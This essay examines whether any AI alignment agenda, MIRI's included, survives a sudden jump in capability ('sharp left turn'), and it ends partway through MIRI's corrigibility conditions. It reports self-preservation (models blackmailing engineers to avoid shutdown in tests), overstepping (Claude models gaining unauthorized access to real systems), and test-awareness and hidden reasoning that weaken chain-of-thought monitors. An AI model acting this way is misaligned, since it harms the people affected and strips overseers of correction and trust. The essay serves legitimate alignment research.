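# The reply that no alignment plan, MIRI's included, handles a sudden jump in AI capability

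## The charge against developers' plans and the reply to it

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, have published similar plans for doing this. Each plan is to build a system, look for faults in its behavior, fix them, and apply the lessons to the next, somewhat more capable system. Critics object that this method breaks down if a system's abilities ever jump suddenly, because the lessons may no longer apply. One reply is that nobody, including the critics, has a plan for such a jump.

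The best known of these critics work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it, Nate Soares has led it for most of the past decade, and together they wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI began as a technical research group, but *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive abilities. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

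### Soares's argument

In June 2022, Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay about a scenario he called the "sharp left turn". LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, defines it as a case where an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains during training, but the alignment that held at earlier stages does not. Generalizing here means still working in situations unlike those the system trained on.

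Developers train a modern AI system by gradient descent, which adjusts the system's internal numbers a little after each attempt so that later attempts score better. Soares doubts that everything the system can do comes from this process. Evolution never selected humans for rocket engineering, yet they landed on the Moon, because brains that evolved for other problems turned out to be good enough for this one. In a follow-up that July, Soares added that much of what modern humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks, outside the genome. If an AI's abilities also come to grow outside training, a developer who corrects the system through training may have no quick way to reach the part that matters.

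Soares next claims that skills reinforce one another and goals do not. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, and a system that has learned some of these lessons is better placed to learn the rest. He therefore compares general competence to a well that a system slides into once it comes near the edge. He calls the goal that this competence serves a free parameter, because good reasoning helps with nearly any goal. Nothing pulls the system as strongly towards the particular goal its makers had in mind.

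So far, the argument implies only that alignment would lag behind capability. Soares thinks the jump in capability would also damage the alignment a system already had. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. If its makers have trained it to accept shutdown, that training is enough while the system is weak. Soares expects the training to fail once the system can work out how shutdown would interfere with its goal. He compares this to birth control. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants by giving them appetites that tended to produce children. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept the appetites and invented contraception rather than making descendants their aim.

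In an invented example, researchers at a company called OpenMind train their systems in games and simulations and find them easy to direct. The systems let certain characters remove them from play, avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as well as any others. The researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's capability jumps suddenly, and its training against reasoning errors carries over to new domains while its training to accept shutdown does not. The researchers' earlier observations were accurate but did not show which training would carry over.

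If Soares is right, good behaviour in present systems is weak evidence about later ones, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He admits that this is an awkward feature of his argument. He says his view would shift if a technical understanding of intelligence contradicted his picture, or if AI passed certain thresholds of ability with no sharp turn, though he could not say in advance which thresholds. Where he introduces the turn, he describes himself as "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". The only historical support is the human case, and he grants that human engineers can foresee trouble and adjust in ways natural selection could not.

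Soares himself answers two common misreadings. The turn could come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, but it doesn't have to. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He also doesn't think alignment is extraordinarily hard. In 2022 he called it a normal scientific problem that almost nobody was working on.

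### The continuity premise

The developers' plans assume roughly the opposite, that capabilities will grow gradually enough for developers to test and correct safety methods along the way. This assumption is called the continuity premise here. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state it outright for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work). The researchers "rely on approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps so long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, rise fairly gradually. This lets them test their approach as they go, prepare for the capabilities that might plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and put off the problem of arbitrarily powerful systems.

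They concede that if the premise were false, and AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, there would very likely be "some major problem that we failed to foresee". They add that AI does not appear to be progressing that way.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect a single moment at which AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects AGI to arrive as one more step in a series of steadily more useful systems, and reasons that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It therefore thinks releasing a model to the public helps safety, because real use reveals faults that laboratory testing would miss.

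Shah and colleagues say their premise assumes no limit on progress per calendar year, and they find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration. Research effort is one of their inputs, so if AI systems supplied it in bulk, capabilities could multiply within months and the premise would still be true. People would then have very little time to notice and fix problems. For that case they propose handing more of the safety work to AI. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), a piece by one author who does not speak for the whole institute, criticizes OpenAI's approach for the same weakness. OpenAI expects that within a few years AI will begin to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. Even if a change that large followed a trend line perfectly, being able to predict it would not make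 it manageable.

Soares rejects the premise, arguing that even a continuous process can produce a sudden jump. Natural selection worked continuously, he points out, yet it produced a species that broke sharply with the trend in how fast, how high and with how much cargo animals could travel. MIRI also has an argument that doesn't depend on a sudden jump. According to *The Problem*, some failures can appear only when a system has a real opportunity to seize power, and tests on weaker systems can't reproduce that, just as watching a candidate play a board game can't show whether they would abuse high office. A developer could therefore be right about continuity and still face one decisive test without a rehearsal. The reply addresses only the narrower complaint about sudden jumps.

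### The charge and the reply, step by step

Put together from Soares's essays and MIRI's later writing, the charge runs:

1. Developers' alignment plans depend on finding and correcting faults in each system before a far more capable one exists.
2. In a sharp left turn a system becomes far more capable, its alignment fails to carry over, and it may resist correction from then on.
3. So the developers' plans fail if a sharp left turn happens.
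4. A sharp left turn is likely enough that a plan has to allow for it, and the result could be human extinction.
5. Anyone building something that could kill everyone has to show beforehand that it will not.
6. Therefore developers should not go on building towards superintelligence on the strength of these plans.

The first three steps are less contentious than they look, since Shah and colleagues concede something close to the third. Most of the factual dispute is over the fourth, and Soares goes further than that step because he thinks the turn will come. The fifth, a principle about the burden of proof, comes from the 2025 response to OpenAI. In 2022 Soares asked only that more researchers work on the problem, so a reader can accept his diagnosis without accepting the demand to stop.

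The reply can be set out in the same way:

1. No available technical agenda (a research programme meant to produce methods for aligning advanced AI) would keep a system aligned through a sharp left turn.
2. That includes the critics' own research.
3. A failing that every available agenda shares is no reason to give up any one of them.
4. Therefore the charge gives developers no reason to change course.

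People on both sides have made statements that support the factual half of the reply. In a July 2022 survey of other people's plans, which found that most of them avoided the problem, Soares wrote, "I tried to solve the problem myself for a few years, and failed." *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki was not talking about sharp left turns in particular, and his conclusion was the opposite of the reply's, since he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. The argument from "nobody has solved this" to "so we need not change course" must therefore depend on the third step, which is a claim about what follows from a shared failure.

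Replying that no plan handles the jump is different from denying that the jump will happen. There is a serious case for denial. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, for example, sets out the argument that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities do, though it ends up mostly pessimistic. If that argument succeeds, the charge fails at its fourth step, whether or not MIRI has a plan. The reply does not dispute the fourth step. Soares made the same distinction in 2022 when he complained that he had heard objections to the existence of the problem but no proposed solution. Someone can consistently argue both that the jump will not come and that MIRI could not handle it if it did. But evidence for gradual progress supports only the denial. When Shah and colleagues say that progress does not look discontinuous, they are denying the jump, or at least the extreme version of it, and making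 no claim about their critics.

### Three versions of the reply

People who say that nobody has a plan may mean quite different things by it.

One meaning of the reply is that **nobody can meet this standard, so it is unfair**. Shah and colleagues come closest to saying this in print when they explain why they favour methods that fit current systems. Other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, they write, "but it is unclear that they will be ready in time". This is a reason to choose one line of research over another, but they do not call anyone's standard unfair, so the complaint in that form is a reconstruction. It also overstates what the critics ask for. Soares calls the pursuit of provable guarantees "silly", and he would call an AGI safe if the chance of its killing more than a billion people were below 50%.

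The reply can also mean **you have nothing better, so we carry on**. This is a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which answers a criticism by saying that it applies to the critic as well. It is the bluntest version of the reply, and it too is a reconstruction, since none of the developers' statements discussed here contains it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives different reasons for continuing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Someone who means that cannot also rely on the *tu quoque*, because if safe AI turned out to be impossible, Amodei's condition would require Anthropic to stop, however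 poor MIRI's research had been.

The last meaning is that **your halt is not a technical answer**. Amodei (2026) discusses a similar objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Looking back at the 2023 proposals to pause AI development, he says the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that the models of that period were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI, and that slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is an objection to gaining time with no use for it, and he no longer thinks it counts against slowing down. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two spent doing so could greatly reduce the risk.

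The critics accept the narrow point that coordination does not itself solve alignment. In the July 2022 survey, Soares imagined someone proposing that AI companies form an alliance and stop racing, and answered that "it's not an attempt to solve this hard technical problem". He thought global coordination was out of reach at the time, but allowed that enough of it would be a way to win. MIRI now asks governments for a halt that would last until superintelligence can be aligned. A halt would not align AI by itself, and MIRI does not claim that it would. The halt is meant to ensure that nobody needs an alignment method before one exists.

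Anyone judging the reply must first ask whether any technical agenda, MIRI's or another's, handles a sudden jump. If one does, the reply is false and developers should be looking at that agenda. If none does, the next question is whether a shared failure excuses the people building the systems or only shows that the danger is general. They must also ask whether governments could bring about and enforce the halt, and whether a proposal to wait counts as a plan at all. Even someone who rejects the reply on all these points would still have to decide whether a single developer has reason to stop or slow down when its rivals will not.

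## Whether any technical agenda handles a sudden jump in capability

Taken literally, the reply is true by definition, because a sharp left turn includes a loss of alignment, so no plan can preserve alignment through one. The useful question is whether an agenda handles the jump in capability alone, in which a system's abilities grow very fast across many domains and its goals may or may not change. An agenda *handles* the jump if its researchers can give a good reason beforehand why the system would still pursue the goals its makers intended, or why its makers could restore those goals before the system did lasting harm.

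Soares applied a similar test to about a dozen proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). Most of them would give AI some desirable property, and he asks why that property would survive when so much else in the system changes. In his view, some proposals miss the problem because nothing in them answers this question, and others try to avoid it by ensuring that nobody has to rely on a system that has made the jump. A few attack the problem, meaning that the research would solve at least part of it if it achieved what the researchers hope. That is still far from handling a jump, because researchers can work on the right problem for years without producing anything a developer could use.

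Most of the survey consists of imagined conversations. Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood several of the people in them, and he published without comments from most of them. The survey is therefore better evidence of what his test requires than of what anyone else believed. But even readers who find his criticism too vague to act on can ask whether other plans handle a sudden jump in capability.

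### Truthfulness, latent knowledge and natural abstractions

One proposal, which Soares associates with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, is to train AI systems to be truthful. A developer could then ask a system whether it was planning to deceive anyone and, if so, how to fix it, while the system was still weak enough to fix. Soares objects that nobody has said why truthfulness instilled by training would survive a jump in capability any better than other trained traits.

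To show how far off an answer is, Soares considers the simpler goal of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, so there is little room to argue about what counts, and this AI would not need to accept correction. Soares still thinks people have basically no idea how to build it. They could train a system to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he expects it would do something else after the jump, as humans did when they invented birth control.

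Truth is a harder target than diamond because whether an answer is truthful depends on what the operators take it to mean, how the AI translates concepts that humans lack, and which omissions are innocent. A method that kept a system truthful through the jump would be an enormous advance, but the proposal assumes that method, so by Soares's test it does not address the problem.

In a more elaborate idea, *eliciting latent knowledge*, developers would train a second system alongside the main one to report what the main one knows, including what its own outputs don't reveal. A third system would use those reports to look for bad behaviour, so that further training could remove it. Proponents hope that if training can produce an intelligent system, similar training can produce one that decodes it.

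Soares's first complaint, which he makes about training in general, is that it may not reach abilities the system picked up elsewhere. His second is that the decoder could stop working just as the main system becomes dangerous. Someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution might get good at reading the visual cortex, and the scans might go on working as far as the primates. But once one species invented language and abstract mathematics, a tool that could show what an animal sees would not be much help in following its thoughts about topology. If the decoder can follow such an alien mind, it has quite plausibly made the jump itself, and then somebody has to explain why its reports would stay honest, which is the truthfulness problem again.

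This is probably the best argument in the survey, because it applies to any method in which one AI watches another. If the watcher falls behind the other AI, it can't understand what it sees, and if it keeps up, its makers need a reason to trust it. The argument could fail, because checking may take less ability than doing, and a watcher might be very good at its one task without having goals of its own. But anyone who relies on checking being easier has to say how much easier it is and why that would remain true during a jump.

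Soares is kinder to John Wentworth's work on *natural abstractions*. Wentworth suspects that concepts share a common format that depends more on the structure of the world than on the mind that learns them. If he is right, and researchers worked out the format, they could locate a concept inside an AI even after the AI had rethought most of what it knew. They might then choose which concepts it pursues. Under this proposal, the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability because the AI would still be thinking about the same world.

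Soares considers this a real attempt at the problem, though he doubts the central hypothesis. Finding a concept inside an AI is also only one step towards making the AI pursue it. And the Wentworth he imagines admits to spending most of his time on describing human values instead.

Soares contrasts this with Eric Drexler's proposal to split AI into narrow services, none of which has long-term goals. If these services could make the world safe, nobody would have to align a system whose capabilities had suddenly jumped. Soares calls this routing around the problem. He expects that the services would be too weak to matter or that one of them would contain enough general intelligence to recreate the problem.

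As of 2022, no proposal in the survey handled the jump. Soares counted natural abstractions, ambitious interpretability research and some MIRI-supported theory among the work that at least tried to address it. He didn't expect any particular agenda of this kind to succeed, but if he saw a hundred of them, pursued by two hundred people and failing for largely unrelated reasons, he would "start to think that maybe the odds are in our favor".

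### What developers rely on now

The field has changed a great deal since 2022, but the same question applies to newer plans. The approach that Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind in April 2025 has two lines of defence. The first is to train an aligned model. AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone, and researchers look for the situations where that oversight matters most, so that good behaviour carries over to other situations. The second, which comes from computer security, is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Developers monitor it and limit its access so that it can do little damage even if the training failed.

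The second line could work even if alignment doesn't survive the jump, as long as monitors still detect harm and restrictions still hold. A sudden jump puts both in doubt, since developers would have designed them for a weaker system. If the monitor is another AI, Soares's argument about the decoder also applies to it.

The approach of Shah and colleagues covers systems at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They leave "goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence" to future work, and goal drift is close to what Soares is worried about. They also say that their plan assumes capability will not jump suddenly, and the paper's extended abstract gives no separate procedure for a case where that assumption fails. The plan does favour safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly, which would help in a fast but continuous acceleration,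 where somebody still has time to notice that the measures are needed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has not claimed to have an answer either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (2025) explains that he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the company great if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them. If the problems are well beyond what those methods can solve, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". The sharp left turn is one of the clearest examples anyone has proposed of a problem beyond those methods.

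OpenAI's position is similar, judging by Pachocki's doubts about how far any lab has solved alignment and monitoring. One of the main ways developers monitor a model is by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), OpenAI has reported that this reasoning is less useful for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Chain-of-thought monitoring has become a weaker safeguard over ordinary steps between models, so it is unlikely to hold up through a sudden jump.

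### Handing alignment research to AI

If AI causes the jump by speeding up research, perhaps it can speed up alignment research too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) justifies the work on the grounds that automation would let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

The results so far are good. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about half an hour, and kept improving its score on public safety benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' general ability.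 They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks, did worse. Starting the agents from human ideas did not help.

A benchmark could measure whether a fix for these problems had worked. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, and contrast them with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. On those tasks, people could misjudge an automated researcher's work and miss its mistakes. Whether alignment would survive a sudden jump in capability is similarly hard to check, because there is no benchmark for it.

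Steven Byrnes raises a further objection in his 2025 review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers perhaps 50% more productive. But he thinks a tenfold gain, or AI that replaces the researchers, would need the kind of autonomous AI that makes alignment urgent. He calls relying on such AI for the solution a "chicken-and-egg error". The 2026 results weaken this objection for problems with a clear score, since the agents beat experienced people without needing their guidance, but it still stands for other work.

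Automated alignment research can handle a sudden jump only if AI becomes good enough to find a solution, and people can recognize it, before AI is capable enough to need one. A gradual rise in capability leaves time for that. In a sudden rise, the AI doing the research may itself be the system that needs aligning.

### Interpretability and debate

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Soares endorsed it in 2022, but set three conditions for it to solve the hard part of the problem. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the jump. The system's architecture would have to let people point it at a concept of their choosing. And the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to do the pointing. He was sceptical of all three, and expected interpretability to be more useful in support of another plan.

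Two leading teams have since moved away from the version of interpretability that could meet those conditions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategic pivot by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Anthropic's team once aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Lindsey writes that it now gives priority to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic research. Both choices make sense if today's models are the main concern, but they leave fewer people working on the kind of understanding Soares had in mind.

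One recent method comes close to eliciting latent knowledge. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery and never directly rewards faithful or even readable descriptions, but the descriptions were still informative. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

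Because both readers begin as copies of the model, a developer could make new ones each time the model improves. This partly answers the worry that a decoder will fall behind, but it also raises the other half of Soares's argument. If the model has become far more capable, so have the copies, and accurate recovery doesn't guarantee an honest description. In principle, two capable copies could pass information in wording that means something different to a human reader.

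Some researchers prefer to start from theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. In an idealized mathematical version, where both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can directly check only simple claims can reach correct answers to much harder questions. This addresses part of the problem by giving a reason why weak judges could supervise strong systems.

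But the mathematical result concerns perfect play inside the debate, and a developer also needs to know what the system does outside it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 proposal that Irving co-wrote, addresses this by continuing to train the system while it is in use, so that it stays honest. Soares expects this sort of correction to stop working after the jump. Debate may be a good way to supervise systems somewhat smarter than their judges, but it gives no independent reason to think that a system would stay honest after a change in where its abilities come from.

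### Whether alignment training carries over to new situations

Reasoning alone can't easily settle what would survive a jump, so it helps to know how well alignment training carries over to ordinary new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed evidence. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models from across the industry sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would fix more than the particular scenarios Anthropic had caught.

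The team tested models in invented situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. The team then generated new transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values and reasoning, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

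Training on conversations much less similar to the test worked equally well. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the result that had taken about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%.

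In other experiments the team trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. A model that had practised giving advice also behaved better when it had to act. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment training only ever teaches a narrow habit.

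What carries over seems to depend heavily on how the training is done. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values before identical alignment training, and the models could come out with different values. Developers can evidently influence what a model learns from its alignment training, but that training, and the behaviour it rewards, does not by itself settle which values the model ends up with.

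Low scores can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that Sonnet 4.5 seemed 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations but had learned to tell when it was being tested. For their own experiments, Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training ended before the blackmail scenario became public. Those models could not have read about it, though they might still have suspected a test.

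Seven months later, Lindsey gave a gloomier account from inside the same company, saying that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carried over surprisingly well but that the most obvious kind did not.

Real incidents support the gloomier account. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models undergoing security tests had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems on three occasions. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to two faults in the models' alignment: motivated reasoning,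 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

None of this tests a jump in capability, because in the experiments the situation changed while the model stayed about as capable as before. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer today has not yet gone through the change that worries Soares, in which a system becomes much more capable and so comes to understand things about its own goals and options that it could not grasp during training.

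Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through a further stage of training, but that stage used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction. A closer test would put an aligned model through a large amount of training that improved its abilities and had nothing to do with its values. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Each new model also gets its own alignment training. The same goes for the automated researchers' success on larger models. In both cases, the technique carries over to a new system, and developers have time to apply it. Soares asks whether a single system would stay aligned as it became more capable than the people correcting it.

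Lindsey's statement is not a test of a jump either, since it describes training on models that already exist. Still, if training fails to carry over a short distance, that is a reason to doubt it over a long one. Success over a short distance is probably weaker evidence, because a long distance may bring problems that a short one does not.

One response tries to narrow the gap that Soares describes. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) proposes training models on the decisions a far more capable system would face, such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if it got the chance. The paper also warns that this training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system that can work out what is going on.

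### The case that no special answer is needed

The test may be too strict, because nobody needs a special plan if the ordinary techniques would still work after the jump. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the best-known argument for this view, starting with Soares's only historical example.

Pope says humans leapt ahead for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and evolution passes on only small genetic changes. Humans reduced this loss by passing knowledge down through culture. In Pope's rough calculation, if a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than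 genes.

AI developers don't waste learning on a comparable scale, so they have no similar gain to make by preserving it. They already put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than millions of small ones that they then delete. Pope says that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build a learning process that ignores human values, give it billions of times more resources than the process supervising it, and let it run unwatched. Nobody would do this, even if they cared only about capability.

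He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AI could speed up AI research or seek out new data to train itself on. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave room for experiments. He also expects alignment techniques to keep working. He lists eight, including training on human feedback, alongside eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to divide computing power between a model's size and its data. He sees no advance that would make any of the techniques fail, though some would need adjusting, as is normal in engineering. He makes an exception for interpretability, because a new architecture may need new tools. He also regards AI that refines its own training data as riskier, because feedback loops could carry it away from human values.

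This is a good objection to the evolution analogy, but it is weaker as evidence that alignment would survive a jump. Pope expects the eight techniques to be compatible with the eleven advances, and he calls for people to measure whether they are. His examples are also improvements that human researchers made between one model and the next, with time to retrain. Pope's argument is enough if developers can reapply their techniques after every jump, but Soares is concerned with a jump where they can't.

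Pope and others also argue that alignment generalizes *further* than capabilities do. As Byrnes fairly summarizes the argument, people generally find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that learns human preferences could therefore learn what people think of actions that neither they nor it can yet carry out. If it later became able to make a super-plague, it would already know that it shouldn't.

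Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he doesn't think this rules out a sharp left turn. Human knowledge grows because people generate ideas, pick out the ones that make sense, and build on them. He thinks Pope explains how people pass ideas on but not how they select and build on them. People have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with roughly the brains they had 100,000 years ago. An AI that could carry out this whole process unaided might also go far beyond its training without more computing power.

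In place of evolution, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev, who builds humans and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to injury, and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, where the design works. When she comes back today, the drives are still there, but people have invented ice cream, video games and contraception, and do many things she never planned for. Ev isn't stupid, and her tests were accurate, but they could not include the options people later created for themselves.

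Byrnes admits that developers have advantages over Ev. They can look inside their systems, and they needn't leave them alone for 100,000 years. He also expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. The disagreement is over whether an AI's good motives would stay in place while it kept revising its own ideas. A firm motive to be helpful can guide an AI in situations nobody foresaw, but the argument about preferences doesn't show that the motive would be firm. Knowing what people want is also different from wanting it, as the case of birth control shows. On whether an AI could reason freely about a technical problem without also rethinking what it wants, Byrnes says the matter "seems neither fine-by-default nor doomed", though he leans pessimistic overall.

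He also argues that the public models of early 2025 could not settle the dispute, because they did not yet run the whole process of discovery to any significant degree. That is less clearly true of the automated researchers of 2026, which propose ideas, test them and keep what works, although they rely on benchmarks for much of the judging. If AI gradually takes over the rest of the process and alignment holds up, that will be evidence for Pope's view.

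### How each agenda does on the test

According to the reply, no available agenda would keep a system aligned through a sudden jump. Outside MIRI, the evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that nobody can yet show that an agenda would do so. If Pope is right, ordinary techniques might be enough. But a developer who relied on that would be making a bet, and the developers' own researchers say the problem remains unsolved.

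| Agenda | What it relies on | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI | Training for honesty lasts after the jump | Misses the problem: offers no reason why honesty would last |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A decoder keeps up with the system and stays honest | Does not handle it: a decoder that keeps up needs aligning too |
| Narrow AI services | Limited systems can make the world safe before a general one jumps | Routes around it |
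| Natural abstractions | Very different minds share a common format for concepts | Attacks part of it, if the hypothesis is true |
| Google DeepMind's approach | Capabilities make no large jump when inputs rise gradually | Assumes the jump away, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge |
| Anthropic's training in values and reasons | Good reasoning in one setting carries over to others | Carries over to some new situations; no test of a jump |
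| AI doing alignment research | AI finds a checkable solution before it needs one | Depends on a gradual rise; works so far where success is measurable |
| Interpretability | Tools still work on difficult concepts after the jump | The ambitious version attacks it; two leading teams have turned to nearer-term work |
| Debate | Honest arguments beat dishonest ones, and training can still correct the system | Attacks the supervision problem; gives no reason why honesty would outlast the jump |
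| Ordinary techniques, as Pope expects | Jumps leave time to test and retrain | Enough if that is true; no answer if it is false |

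## What MIRI's own technical research achieved

MIRI should be the group most likely to have a technical answer to a sudden jump in AI capability, because from 2013 its main project was a theory of goals and reasoning meant to apply to almost any sufficiently advanced AI, no matter how it was built.

### Agent foundations

MIRI called this work *agent foundations*. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from the claim that good behaviour in tests doesn't show what a system will do elsewhere, because a system that searches for ways to reach a goal may find one its designers never considered. In the paper's example, two researchers set a program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby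 computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant.

Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted developers to know exactly what problem an advanced AI was supposed to solve, and why they should expect a particular design to solve it. Nobody could answer the second question until there were designs to examine, but theorists could start on the first. Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search a tree that large, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate.

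MIRI's researchers asked how a generally intelligent agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. They also looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to AI. A system with reasons to deceive its makers is a poor choice for researching how to remove those reasons, which is a difficulty for developers who now hope to automate alignment research.

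### The shutdown problem

MIRI's work on shutdown is the part of its research closest to the sharp left turn. Soares expects a system to resist shutdown after the jump despite its training. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether an agent could have no reason to resist. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it.

Their model is very simple. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It always picks the action with the highest expected score under its utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number. The researchers wanted a formula that met five conditions:

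1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no reason to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no reason to make them press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

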